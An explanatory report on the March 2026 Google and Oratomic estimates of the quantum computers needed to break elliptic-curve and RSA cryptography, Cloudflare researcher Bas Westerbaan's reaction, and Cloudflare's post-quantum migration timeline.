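# Cybersecurity researchers' reactions to the Google and Oratomic papers on quantum code-breaking

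## What the Google and Oratomic papers said

Public-key cryptography lets two strangers communicate privately over an open network and check each other's identity. Web browsing, messaging, software updates and cryptocurrencies all depend on it. A large enough quantum computer would break the kinds in common use, though no publicly known machine is close to that size. At the end of March 2026, two groups, one at Google and one centred on a Californian start-up called Oratomic, separately published estimates of how large the machine would need to be. Both estimates were well below earlier ones. The two papers concern different hardware, though press accounts often merged them into a single finding. How alarming the figures look depends a good deal on which paper and which kind of key is being considered.

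### What a quantum computer would break

A server that uses public-key cryptography has a public key and a matching private key. It is secure as long as the private key is too hard to work out from the public one. RSA, the older of the two common kinds, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In the widely used RSA-2048, that number is 2,048 bits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem and uses much shorter keys, typically of 256 bits. The curve P-256 protects much of the web, and Bitcoin and Ethereum use the curve secp256k1 for signatures.

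These keys both protect data and prove identity, and a quantum computer threatens the two uses differently. When a browser connects to a website, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret, which they then use to encrypt their traffic. An eavesdropper can record that traffic today and read it once a quantum computer exists, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". So anything that has to stay secret for decades is arguably already exposed.

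Authentication, or proving identity, relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key signs, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Browsers trust a website's public key because a certificate authority, an organisation they accept, has signed it. Recording old signatures doesn't help an attacker, because forging a new one requires a working quantum computer. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, the Google paper, list software and firmware updates, electronic passports and administrators' logins to cloud servers among the things that elliptic curves secure. An attacker with a quantum computer that could forge those signatures could take over systems instead of only reading their traffic.

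RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are both vulnerable to a quantum algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Shor's algorithm efficiently solves factoring and the discrete logarithm by exploiting a regular mathematical structure that the two problems share. Symmetric encryption, in which the two sides already share a secret key, has no known structure of that kind. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up the search through possible keys but only reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. Against a 256-bit key, an attacker would still need about 2 to the power 128 steps, which is out of reach for any foreseeable machine. The common headline that quantum computers will "break encryption" is therefore too broad, because they would break the public-key step in which the two sides agree on a key, but not the cipher that encrypts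 the message.

Post-quantum cryptography, the replacement for vulnerable algorithms, runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that no known quantum method, including Shor's algorithm, solves efficiently. The main US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Some systems use a hybrid scheme, which runs an older algorithm and a post-quantum one together so that an attacker must break both. Specialists call a machine large and reliable enough to break cryptography in real use a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, and the day one first exists Q-Day. Ostrovsky's 2026 TIME article, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, cites a survey from 2025, before either paper appeared, that put the chance of such a machine within ten years at 39 per cent.

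The headline numbers depend on the distinction between physical and logical quantum bits, or qubits. A qubit is fragile, and small disturbances from outside corrupt it. Engineers therefore plan to spread the information of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over several unreliable ones in the hardware, called physical qubits, and to correct errors as they arise. Shor's algorithm runs on logical qubits. The number of physical qubits engineers must build for each logical qubit depends on the hardware and the error-correcting code.

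### Google's estimate: half a million qubits, for minutes

Babbush and colleagues submitted their paper to a cryptography archive on 30 March 2026, and Google announced it the next day. Most of the nine authors work at Google Quantum AI, the company's laboratory in Santa Barbara. The others include Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford. The journal *PRX Quantum* has since published the paper.

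Google's researchers targeted secp256k1, an elliptic curve used by cryptocurrencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), Google's own summary, gives the sizes of two circuits, the sequences of quantum operations that carry out the calculation. The more compact circuit fits within 1,200 logical qubits and takes 90 million Toffoli gates, while the faster one takes only 70 million gates but needs up to 1,450 logical qubits. A Toffoli gate is an elementary operation on three qubits that flips the third if the first two are both 1. It takes a lot of resources to run reliably, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long the calculation takes, while the number of logical qubits largely determines how big the machine has to be. Google published the sizes without the circuits, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which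 shows that the team has a circuit of the stated size without revealing anything else about it.

Earlier designs had a low count of either logical qubits or Toffoli gates, but not both. According to Babbush and colleagues, the most compact published circuit needed about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. The physicist Daniel Litinski had reduced the gate count to about 200 million, but his design needed more than twice as many logical qubits and roughly 9 million physical qubits. Google's circuits come close to the lowest previously known logical qubit count and use fewer Toffoli gates than any previously known design.

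To estimate the number of physical qubits needed, the team assumed a superconducting chip like those Google already makes, but far larger, with each qubit connected to its four neighbours and about one operation in a thousand going wrong. With the surface code, the standard error-correcting code for such chips, the machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, or about 400 for each logical one. Google describes this as a nearly 20-fold reduction from Litinski's 9 million. That figure is for a photonic machine, which computes with light, so the comparison is not exact, though nobody disputes that the drop is large.

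The running time assumes 10 microseconds for the control electronics to react at each Toffoli gate, plus half as much again for overhead. At 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23. Half of the work is the same for every key, so a machine that does it in advance needs about 9 or 12 minutes once it receives a particular key. The different figures have caused some confusion. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* gives 18 minutes, and *Expert commentary*, by Andersen and Greplova (2026), two physicists at the Dutch institute QuTech, gives "around 10 minutes", but both report the same result fairly.

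Babbush and colleagues think that denser error-correcting codes might shrink the chip further, to around 100,000 physical qubits. Those codes need each qubit to connect to seven others, some of them far away on the chip, and nobody had shown that on a superconducting device when the paper appeared. The researchers consider a chip with half a million simpler qubits better understood and probably more feasible.

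### Oratomic's estimate: ten thousand atoms, for much longer

Oratomic's hardware offers long-range connections. Its qubits are single neutral atoms held in place by lasers, which can also move any atom next to any other. Oratomic's paper came out on the same day as Google's. Caltech's *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) lists all nine authors, including Madelyn Cain; John Preskill, one of the founders of the field; and Manuel Endres, whose Caltech group builds large arrays of atoms. Several, including chief executive Dolev Bluvstein, belong to Oratomic and have a commercial stake in the paper's conclusion, as Google's authors do in theirs. Dotson (2026), in *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+*, reports that by 8 October Oratomic had raised a total of $775 million, at a valuation of $5.5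 billion.

Oratomic's authors did not devise a new way of attacking elliptic curves. For those keys they took Google's two circuit sizes as given and asked how few atoms could run them. The papers are separate, then, but not wholly independent, and if Google's gate counts turned out to be wrong, Oratomic's running times for elliptic curves would move with them. (Google counted gates for secp256k1, whereas Oratomic's headline running time is for P-256. Both curves have 256 bits, and Google's authors also expect their figures to hold for similar curves.)

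The saving comes from error-correcting codes called high-rate quantum low-density parity-check codes, which let the machine's memory hold 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 atoms, about three and a half atoms each. Ostrovsky gives the figure as three, compared with 100 to 1,000 in earlier atomic designs. That is right for the memory but too low for the whole machine, which also needs atoms to check for errors and do the calculation. The smallest complete design has 9,739 atoms, or about eight per logical qubit, which is still far fewer than Google's 400. Cain told Caltech that the results cut qubit counts "by up to two orders of magnitude".

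Atom-based machines are slow, however. The Oratomic paper assumes that one round of error checking takes a millisecond, compared with about a microsecond on a superconducting chip, and in its smaller designs the Toffoli gates have to run one after another. On the middle-sized machine, which has about 12,000 atoms, each Toffoli gate takes about a quarter of a second on average. Google's smaller circuit has 90 million of these gates, so breaking one P-256 key would take 264 days. The smallest machine has less working space and spends nearly a second on each gate, which raises the total to roughly 900 days, or two and a half years. Andersen and Greplova put it at "almost 3 years", a difference that rounding probably explains.

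To run faster, an atomic machine has to perform many gates in parallel, which takes more atoms. The authors project that a machine with about 26,000 atoms, running up to 130 Toffoli gates at once, would break a P-256 key in ten days. Their summary gives the looser figure of a few days, which is one reason press reports differ.

On every design, breaking RSA-2048 takes far longer than breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. Against ordinary computers, the elliptic curves are, if anything, stronger, but Andersen and Greplova explain that the order reverses for a quantum computer because the shorter key makes for a smaller calculation. They give a time of 100 years to break one RSA-2048 key on the smallest kind of machine. Oratomic reduces this to 97 days, but only with about 102,000 atoms.

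| Design | Physical qubits | Time for one 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Time for one RSA-2048 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratomic, smallest | about 10,000 (11,000 for RSA) | about 2.5 years | about 100 years |
| Oratomic, middle | about 12,000 (13,000 for RSA) | 264 days | decades |
| Oratomic, fastest | about 26,000 (102,000 for RSA) | 10 days | 97 days |
| Google | under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes | no estimate in this paper |

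The claim that "10,000 qubits" could break the internet's cryptography "in days" combines figures for two different machines. The designs also differ in how much work supports them. For the two smaller designs, the Oratomic team built and simulated many of the components, although it had to extrapolate the lowest error rates from simulations at higher ones. The middle design also requires its atoms to make no more than about seven errors in 10,000 operations, compared with ten for the qubits in Google's chip. The ten-day figure also depends on parallel operations that researchers had tested only at a much smaller scale, and on codes that the team had not yet published. The team calls the figure preliminary, and other physicists have been blunter about its assumptions.

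The two machines would also suit different attacks. Babbush and colleagues divide quantum computers into "fast-clock" ones, such as superconducting chips, and "slow-clock" ones, such as arrays of atoms. A fast-clock machine could break a key while a transaction is still under way. A machine that takes 264 days could not, but it could break a key that stays in use for years, as the keys of certificate authorities often do. Most web connections use a new secret each time, so breaking one key every nine months would pose little threat to a large store of recorded traffic. Forging the signatures of one well-chosen organisation might be a greater threat.

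### The machines that exist

Google's best processor when the papers came out, Willow, had 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World. The estimate calls for nearly 5,000 times as many. But the Google team warns against expecting steady growth, because progress in this field comes from overcoming particular barriers to scaling, and the machines may grow quickly once one is overcome.

Researchers have already trapped more atoms at once than Oratomic's smallest design requires. In March 2026 the record was an array of just over 6,000. In November, *Trapping 11 thousand atoms in a tweezer array* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reported holding 11,000 with a single flat optical element. But calculations had used only hundreds of atoms by the time of the Oratomic paper, and Caltech describes the next step as enlarging the arrays while keeping error rates low.

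Keeping the computer running long enough is a separate difficulty, because atoms escape from their traps and have to be replaced without disrupting a calculation that lasts for months. Atom Computing's *Quantum Error Correction with Toric Code* describes a demonstration of roughly this, in which the company detected missing atoms, replaced them in real time and kept an error-corrected memory going. The result is encouraging for the atomic approach, but the demonstration only stored information, while Oratomic's design would have to keep more than a thousand logical qubits intact through tens of millions of operations.

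Nobody knows which kind of hardware will be able to break codes first. The Berkeley computer scientist Umesh Vazirani told Ostrovsky that this was the "million-dollar question". Google seems unsure as well, since it announced an atomic programme of its own, in addition to its superconducting one, on 24 March, less than a week before the two papers came out.

### The part AI played

The Oratomic team credits artificial intelligence with part of the result. Robert Huang, a co-founder of the company, told Ostrovsky that the team's key algorithms had at first performed "about 1,000 times worse", too badly for the design to work. Without expecting much, he then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that has language models such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude propose changes to a program, keeps the best versions and repeats the process. The tool went through thousands of ideas and, by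 his account, combined earlier results from niche areas of the field in a new way. The team spent months checking its output. Preskill was more measured, saying that humans remained the main drivers of the research because they chose the questions and steered the AI towards useful answers.

According to a single line in an appendix to the paper, a computer search, with help from a language model, found four new error-correcting codes, including those that pack logical qubits so tightly into the memory. Ostrovsky's article refers to an "algorithm", but the paper contains no new code-breaking method discovered by a language model. Shor's algorithm is three decades old, and the gate counts for elliptic curves came from Google. Ostrovsky also writes that the draft does not mention AI in deriving its key results, which is not quite true of the version online.

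Still, most of the saving comes from the packing, so the AI's contribution was substantial if the team's account is correct, which has yet to be independently confirmed. Huang believes that without the AI his team would have tried a few ideas and given up, but this is a guess, and the team has not published a comparison with a search that used no language model. The general claim that AI helps with such searches is plausible. Babbush and colleagues, who have no reason to flatter a competitor, also remark that AI has recently sped up the search for better codes.

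Bluvstein told Ostrovsky in April that the team would publish a follow-up on its use of AI. The Oratomic paper had also cited an "atlas" of atomic quantum memories, then in preparation, for its search method. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest publication is *High-rate qLDPC processors* (Bhardwaj, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which shares six authors with the Oratomic paper. It presents a new family of codes that store one logical qubit in every five atoms, within the range the ten-day estimate assumed. The researchers tested one of these codes on 15 billion simulated operations and saw two failures, which gives the faster designs somewhat better support. But they describe finding the codes by brute force, using theoretical limits to narrow the search and a fast new program to measure each candidate, so it is still unclear how much the language models contributed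 in March.

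## Bas Westerbaan's warning about unprepared systems

Bas Westerbaan was one of the first people outside the two research groups to react in public. He is a mathematician who leads the move to post-quantum cryptography at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic between websites and their visitors. According to a Nature article excerpted in Briefly's *'It's a real shock'*, Cloudflare helps protect a quarter of the world's internet traffic. Westerbaan wrote his doctorate on the foundations of quantum computing and has worked on Cloudflare's migration since he first joined as an intern about seven years ago. He doesn't build quantum computers, though, so he relies on other people's results to judge when one might arrive.

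"It's a real shock for us too," he told Nature, adding that Cloudflare was still digesting the papers but was very concerned. He used the same phrase with Ostrovsky, whose TIME article appeared on 7 April, and there he described what might follow. If a quantum computer arrives before the world has moved to post-quantum cryptography, he said, the result could be data leaks, extortion and businesses going offline. "Almost every system in the world becomes vulnerable altogether to a quantum attacker." ("Altogether" might mean "completely", but in two later interviews he said "all at once", which is probably the sense here.)

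Westerbaan explained his reasons at greater length in *Cloudflare targets 2029 for full post-quantum security*, a post that Cloudflare (2026) published on the day of the TIME article. He then gave two interviews, one on a programme that Cloudflare (2026) aired on 14 April and the other with the podcast Software Engineering Daily in June. In the first interview, he said he was "really worried". The host, his colleague João Tomé, remarked that Westerbaan normally dismissed quantum news as hype. Cloudflare sells security services, so it has something to gain from worried customers, but the commercial motive looks fairly weak because the company includes post-quantum protection in every plan, even the free ones.

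### From a broken key to a leak, a ransom or a false update

Each harm Westerbaan lists begins with an attacker working out a private key or a shared secret, but the steps after that differ.

Data leaks come from recorded traffic that an attacker later decrypts, and some of that data will still be current. Westerbaan told Software Engineering Daily that he still uses passwords from ten years ago. An old recording can therefore give an attacker a working login, which is why his Cloudflare post advises organisations to replace passwords and access tokens once they have upgraded. Upgrading does not protect existing recordings. Cloudflare switched on post-quantum encryption in 2022, but browsers followed slowly, and an older entry in Cloudflare's list of his posts put the protected share of connections at nearly 2 per cent. Most traffic recorded in those years could still be decrypted in principle,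 although an attacker would have to break a separate secret for most connections and would need some idea of which ones were worth breaking.

Attackers could use forged logins to extort organisations or shut down their systems. Administrators often log in to a distant server with a pair of keys instead of a password. The server keeps the public key, and the administrator's computer proves that it holds the private one. Anyone who worked out the private key could log in as the administrator, copy the files and threaten to publish them, or switch the system off and demand payment. Criminals already do all of this by other means, but Westerbaan worries that an attacker would need only one overlooked key that the system still trusts. An organisation that had replaced 99 of its 100 login keys could still be attacked through the last one.

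Software updates could spread the damage much further. A phone accepts an update only if the signature on it matches the manufacturer's public key. If an attacker could forge that signature, the phone would treat the attacker's program as a genuine update. Security specialists have spent years urging people to turn on automatic updates, and Westerbaan points out that every such mechanism would become a way for a quantum attacker to run programs on other people's machines. (The attacker would still have to deliver the false update, by getting into the manufacturer's servers or onto the network the device uses.)

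Westerbaan gives the example of a second-hand car he bought in 2025. It has remote unlocking, but he doubts a car that old will ever get a post-quantum update. He hopes the manufacturer will at least send one last update that disables the update mechanism. Some devices are in a worse position because their makers built the cryptography into the hardware, so the owner can only replace the whole device.

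### One broken certificate authority

Westerbaan's clearest example is the certificate authorities, whose signatures browsers use to check which public key belongs to which website. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities. Each has a root key, the master key on which trust in its other signatures depends, and a quantum attacker would need to break only one of these root keys.

A browser generally accepts a trusted authority's signature for any website, even one that normally uses a different authority. An attacker who could forge the signature of a small authority in a country the victim has never visited could therefore make certificates for the victim's bank, email provider, tax office and work login page, and the browser would treat them all as genuine. The bank's customers would be at risk even if the bank had excellent security and no dealings with that authority.

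The attacker also needs the victim's browser to connect to the wrong machine, which is easiest for someone who controls the network, such as the owner of a café's wireless router. Westerbaan told Software Engineering Daily that an attacker with a forged certificate can answer in place of the victim's bank without contacting the bank. The attacker then receives the password the victim types in.

So someone with a broken root key could impersonate any website, but only to people whose connections they could reach. A government with power over network operators might reach millions of people, while a criminal would reach fewer. The impersonation might also be discovered, because browsers such as Chrome check that certificates appear in public logs, where a website's owner can spot one that nobody ordered. In his Cloudflare post, Westerbaan mentions these logs as one possible protection during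 the years when old and new certificates coexist. But the logs also use signatures and need the same upgrade.

In a milder case, according to Cloudflare, a certificate authority issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up websites, without the company's permission. Those certificates are no longer valid. The authority still had sole control of its root key. If an outsider had the key too, cancelling individual certificates would achieve little, because the outsider could sign more. Browser makers would have to stop trusting the authority, and every honest website that relied on it would quickly need a new certificate from another authority. Some of those sites would probably go offline for a while, even if nobody had attacked them.

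### Why he puts authentication first

For years Cloudflare, like most of the industry, worked on protecting traffic from future decryption before replacing signatures. This order made sense while Q-Day looked distant, because attackers can record traffic today and decrypt it later, but cannot forge a signature until a capable quantum computer exists. As recently as February 2026, Cloudflare called the move to new signatures "less urgent" for this reason in a post about one of its network products.

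Two months later Westerbaan had reversed the order. If Q-Day may be only a few years off, he argues, the comparison is between an attacker who reads data and one who can take control of systems, and he calls the first severe and the second "catastrophic". He also thinks signatures will take longer to replace. An organisation has to install the new kind, and then it has to switch off the old kind everywhere, since an attacker could otherwise push the two sides into falling back on it. After that come the passwords and tokens, and throughout the process the organisation depends on suppliers who may be late. He expects this to take years. (Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much risk is acceptable.)

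He finds further support in Google's behaviour. In late March Google set itself a 2029 deadline and gave authentication priority. Westerbaan called the deadline a "very big deal" in CSO Online's *Cloudflare 'actively adjusting' quantum priorities in wake of Google warning* (2026). He reasons that post-quantum authentication is useful only if a quantum computer is near, so Google must fear one by about 2030, though he concedes that Google has not said so directly. This inference is weaker than the rest of his case, because his own point about slow upgrades offers another explanation. A company that expected Q-Day in 2035 and thought the work on signatures would take most of a decade would also start now.

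Among signatures, Westerbaan would start with the keys that last longest: the root keys of certificate authorities, the keys that sign software, and the keys that programs use to log in to one another. The first quantum computers will be scarce, expensive, and probably slow. Their owners will want keys that justify months of machine time, and a key that gives access until somebody notices the breach is worth more than one that expires next week. The long running times of Oratomic's smaller designs are consistent with this reasoning.

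Westerbaan acknowledges that a fast machine would change an attacker's priorities. Its owner could decrypt many recorded conversations and might prefer to do only that, because forging a certificate, unlike reading silently, can expose the attacker. He cites Sophie Schmieg of Google, who compares this to the Allies' reading of German Enigma messages in the Second World War. Physics World instead suggests that slower machines would suit archived data, where the attacker is in no hurry. That could be true of a few exceptionally valuable recordings, but a slow machine would break too few keys to decrypt much of a large archive, so Westerbaan's view looks more plausible. His case for putting authentication first therefore depends partly on a slow machine arriving first. He expects that, but he told Cloudflare's programme that he did not know which kind would come first.

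### How much "almost every system" covers

Westerbaan notes several exceptions to his claim. Symmetric encryption remains secure, and he says the biggest misconception about quantum computing is that people must replace common 128-bit symmetric keys with longer ones. Some very old systems are also safe because they use only symmetric encryption, and he joked to Software Engineering Daily that there is a "sweet spot" for systems too old to have adopted the vulnerable kind of encryption.

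The web had also made more progress than the quotation suggests. When he spoke to TIME, over 65 per cent of human traffic to Cloudflare already used post-quantum encryption, so an eavesdropper who recorded it could not decrypt it later with a quantum computer. By December the share of connections had reached 73 per cent, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). But these figures cover only the visitor's connection to Cloudflare. Cloudflare often connects separately to the website's own server, and that connection may still use older cryptography.

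More importantly, the percentages don't measure authentication. Westerbaan said in June that nobody had yet deployed post-quantum certificates on the public web, and GeekRadar reports that in December the protected 73 per cent still relied on older certificates to prove which site the visitor had reached. "Almost every system" is therefore close to literally true of authentication on the public web, but too broad for secrecy, at least for new web traffic.

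A vulnerable system may still not be worth attacking. Westerbaan's example is the gate of an office car park, which probably uses cryptography that a quantum computer could break. At worst, someone with a very expensive machine would probably get free parking. He suggests that organisations imagine that a quantum computer already exists and ask, for each system, what would happen next. He advises against starting with a list of all the keys, since the list won't show which ones protect anything important. Some systems will turn out to be more exposed than anyone thought, while for others the owner can accept the risk or find a way around it. For equipment that industries can't easily upgrade, his colleague Sharon Goldberg proposes sending its traffic through a quantum-safe tunnel, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*.

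Westerbaan expects that "even petty criminals" will eventually have access to quantum computers that can break keys. Companies already rent out small quantum computers over the internet, investors in larger ones will want their money back, and a provider can't easily tell what a customer's quantum program is for. He gives no date, and his prediction depends on providers and governments doing little to restrict such machines. For the first few years, ordinary criminals will surely find it cheaper to trick an employee into giving up a password.

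### Everything failing together

Westerbaan grants that the harms are familiar. Companies lose data every day, and intruders get in, move around and demand money. Security teams have training and routines for all of it. But he says those teams deal with one failure at a time while the rest of the world's systems keep working, whereas with a quantum computer "it will come all at once".

In the June interview, Westerbaan drew a comparison with Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is good at finding security flaws. He called it a preview because it has helped people find ways into software at a faster rate. However, Mythos can find only mistakes that programmers have made, and a carefully written program may have few. A quantum computer would exploit the mathematics that nearly all public-key systems share, so careful programming would not protect them.

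Unprepared systems would become vulnerable "all at once", but attackers could only break into them gradually. At the speeds given in the two papers, Google's hypothetical machine could break about 60 to 80 keys a day, while Oratomic's fastest design could break about 36 a year and its middle-sized design fewer than two a year. The internet has many millions of keys, so even with several machines running, almost every system would go untouched for a long time.

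Much of the argument still holds, for two reasons. First, an enormous number of systems rely on certain keys, such as that of the certificate authority above or a phone maker's update key, and an attacker who broke one of those could reach very many victims without breaking anything else. Second, defenders wouldn't know which keys the attacker had chosen. Every organisation would have to assume its own were among them and replace them in the same few weeks, competing for the same engineers and waiting on the same suppliers. Westerbaan's warning is more convincing as a description of that rush to replace keys than as a forecast of simultaneous break-ins.

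### His odds, and some of his numbers

When Westerbaan started in this field, he expected Q-Day after 2035. In June he told Software Engineering Daily that nobody could exclude a cryptographically relevant quantum computer by 2030. He put the chance for 2029 at "maybe 1%" but gave no figure for 2030. The 1 per cent was a spoken guess, not based on a model, and is a much more modest claim than "a real shock" might suggest.

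Westerbaan moved the date forward because engineers are improving the hardware, theorists are finding better error-correcting codes, and others are reducing the size of the calculation, and each gain multiplies the others. Oratomic, for example, combined its codes with Google's smaller circuits. He adds that laboratories are pursuing several kinds of hardware, and that one would have to believe all of them will get stuck to feel safe. This is a good reason to think that a machine will come eventually, but a much poorer guide to whether it will come in 2030 or 2040, because a technology can advance slowly without getting stuck.

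Some of the figures he gave in the interview were also too favourable to the attacker. He said that Google's method needs 200,000 superconducting qubits, but the total in Google's paper is just under 500,000. He estimated that Oratomic's 10,000-atom machine would take a month or two per key, but the paper's figure for its smallest design is about two and a half years, at least fifteen times as long. He was closer when he said that a more reasonable time would require something like 20,000 atoms; the paper's ten-day design has about 26,000.

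The errors make the remaining gap look smaller than it is, but they don't undo his argument about long-lived keys, many of which stay in use for more than two and a half years. His comparison between the 10,000 atoms required and the 6,000 that physicists had already trapped also makes the gap look smaller, although he added that the trapped atoms were not yet a working computer. Andersen and Greplova write in their QuTech commentary that the number of qubits is a smaller problem for atomic machines than speed, stability and control. The largest arrays now hold more atoms than the smallest design requires, yet nobody is known to have a machine that can break a key, which supports their view.

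Westerbaan is worried but optimistic about the outcome. When asked on the Cloudflare programme whether the internet of 2035 would be "quantum safe or quantum broken", he chose safe. He said that people work only when a deadline is close, and that this one now is. He also said he would have been much more concerned if the news had come six months earlier, before language models became so good at dull engineering work. Most of the upgrade is finding forgotten cryptography in old software, and he thinks the models can do much of the searching, though he would not yet trust them to write the cryptography.

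His later posts have been practical. Cloudflare's list of his posts since April includes an argument for using ML-DSA now instead of waiting for better signatures, and an account of how 1.1.1.1 began checking post-quantum signatures on the records that tell computers where to find websites.

The remedy is also uncertain, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In June Westerbaan said that cryptographers "believe" these problems resist quantum computers. He admitted that the word sounds weak, but pointed out that the older cryptography also rests on a belief, since somebody might discover tomorrow how to factor large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer. Developments at the end of the year cast some doubt on both beliefs. Anthropic published new mathematics on lattice problems, and Cloudflare's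 *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) responded on 1 December that the resulting attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. The next day, GeekRadar reports, three US agencies announced that they had received disclosures affecting some of the cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate, widespread threat from recent advances in AI. On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) cited AI-accelerated research when it moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027.

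## Cloudflare's plan to finish by 2029

On 7 April 2026, the day Westerbaan's warning appeared in TIME, Cloudflare set a 2029 deadline for making all its products, including their authentication, secure against a quantum computer. The company named three interim milestones and said they might change as it learned more. It has met one so far, and on 3 December it brought the final deadline forward to the end of 2027.

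| Milestone | Date set in April | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signatures on connections to customers' own servers | mid-2026 | available since June to customers who set them up |
| Merkle Tree Certificates, a compact new kind, for visitors' connections | mid-2027 | Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue them by the end of March 2027 |
| Post-quantum authentication in the corporate network products | early 2028 | encryption in place, authentication still to come |
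| Everything | 2029 | end of 2027 |

### One milestone met and a deadline moved

Since June, customers have been able to use ML-DSA so that Cloudflare and their own servers can check each other's identity when they connect. In *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*, Valenta and Guthrie explain why this connection was easier to upgrade than the one between visitors and Cloudflare. Cloudflare and its customers already have a relationship, so they can use a private certificate authority instead of waiting for browser makers and public authorities. Cloudflare also sends many visitors' requests over the same connection, so fewer connections need the larger signatures.

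The release was on time, but customers have to create and upload the new certificates themselves. In April, Cloudflare had promised them "no switches to flip". Some of this work is unavoidable because Cloudflare doesn't run its customers' servers. But customers who use Cloudflare Tunnel, which saves them from managing certificates on a public server, don't get post-quantum signatures yet, according to Cloudflare's documentation.

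On 29 September, Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) still gave 2029 as the target, a date the company chose in response to the Google and Oratomic papers. Cloudflare has since moved the target to 2027, which it attributes to AI-accelerated research. El Folio's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 toda su seguridad poscuántica* (2026) also cites the recent warning from US agencies. The second change is therefore not a sign that anyone has further reduced the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break encryption.

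Cloudflare's 2029 target for becoming "fully post-quantum" covers only its own products and infrastructure, GeekRadar notes, and does not set a deadline for websites and browsers in general. A connection is only as secure as the weaker of its two ends, so a visitor with an old browser will gain little from Cloudflare's upgrade.

### Why the old cryptography has to go

Westerbaan described the work to Software Engineering Daily as a sequence of three or four separate pushes. Certificate authorities have to start issuing post-quantum certificates. Browsers, phones and other devices then need the authorities' new root keys, and the software at both ends of a connection has to support the new signatures. Only then can administrators install the new certificates, and they have to keep the old ones too, because some visitors' software will support only those. Many server programs can hold only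 one certificate. If too many of those programs are hard to change, Westerbaan says, engineers may have to define an "ugly" format that combines two certificates into one.

Having both certificates keeps everyone connected, but it does not protect anyone from forgery. Suppose a bank has installed a post-quantum certificate and a customer's browser can read it. An attacker who has broken an old authority's key can still show the browser a forged certificate of the old kind, and the forgery will work if the browser still accepts those. The bank can't prevent this downgrade attack by improving its own certificate. The browser, or whatever else is checking the certificate, has to stop accepting the old kind.

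Administrators of a closed network can upgrade everything and then switch off the old cryptography, but a website that did this would lose visitors who use old browsers. Cloudflare suggests two substitutes. Under "PQ HSTS", a browser would remember that a website supports post-quantum certificates and later refuse anything weaker from it, though presumably this would not help on a first visit. The second is to use the public certificate logs, which could help expose forgeries.

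Browser makers can also withdraw trust from old keys. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to *Google Chrome sets March 15 deadline for major cryptographic overhaul* (Stephanie, 2026). That would be a large step, but the problem remains as long as browsers accept other authorities' RSA keys, which are also vulnerable.

Passwords and access tokens come last. Anyone who changes a password while the system still accepts forged certificates may be giving the new one to an impostor, so passwords and tokens replaced early could need replacing again.

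### Why it takes years

Westerbaan thinks about nine upgrades in ten will be fairly easy, requiring only a software update and a different certificate. The rest include equipment with cryptography built into the hardware and devices bought years ago from companies that may no longer exist. Some websites put signed tokens in their web addresses, and a post-quantum signature would make those addresses far too long. WireGuard, a program for private network connections, relies on each of its opening messages fitting into a single packet. Very small devices may run out of memory, since elliptic-curve key agreement uses about 200 bytes of working memory and ML-KEM uses about 5,000.

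Cloudflare had trouble even with an apparently routine update. Valenta and Guthrie admit that one of its main services had put off updating BoringSSL, a library of cryptographic software, for four years. The service needed the new version for post-quantum signatures. Cloudflare tested it for weeks and released it slowly, but the update also enforced a rule about what each certificate may be used for, and on 10 June a small number of customers' certificates began to count as invalid. Engineers reversed the change and added an exception. Organisations that have barely started will probably have more trouble, because Cloudflare has prepared for this migration since 2019.

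Suppliers can cause delays that an organisation can't control. Cloudflare advises businesses to make post-quantum support a condition of purchase and to ask early what would happen if a critical supplier failed to upgrade. Critical suppliers include banks and utilities, even if the business exchanges no cryptography with them directly. In December, Cloudflare said it would require its own critical vendors to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography. Small customers may have to wait for their suppliers because they lack a large customer's power to make such a demand. The wait will also vary by industry. Goldberg told Help Net Security in April that governments, financial firms and telecommunications companies were ahead, while healthcare, technology and consumer businesses were behind.

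Westerbaan's estimate of "years" seems realistic, because the earlier change to post-quantum encryption took about four years to reach two thirds of human traffic, even though nobody had to switch the old method off. Thirteen months is therefore very little time for authentication. Cloudflare has a better chance than most because it started early, controls its own network and can now get ML-DSA from standard software libraries. Its new deadline may be feasible for Cloudflare but unrealistic for its customers.

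### Which keys come first

Westerbaan's advice to start with long-lived keys assumes that the first machines will be slow. Oratomic's middle-sized design, for example, would need 264 days to break one P-256 key. If a website replaces its key every three months, the attacker would finish long after the key had gone out of use. But Valenta and Guthrie's sample instructions for a private certificate authority create a certificate valid for 30 years. An attacker could spend most of a year breaking an old-style key with that lifetime and still have decades to use it.

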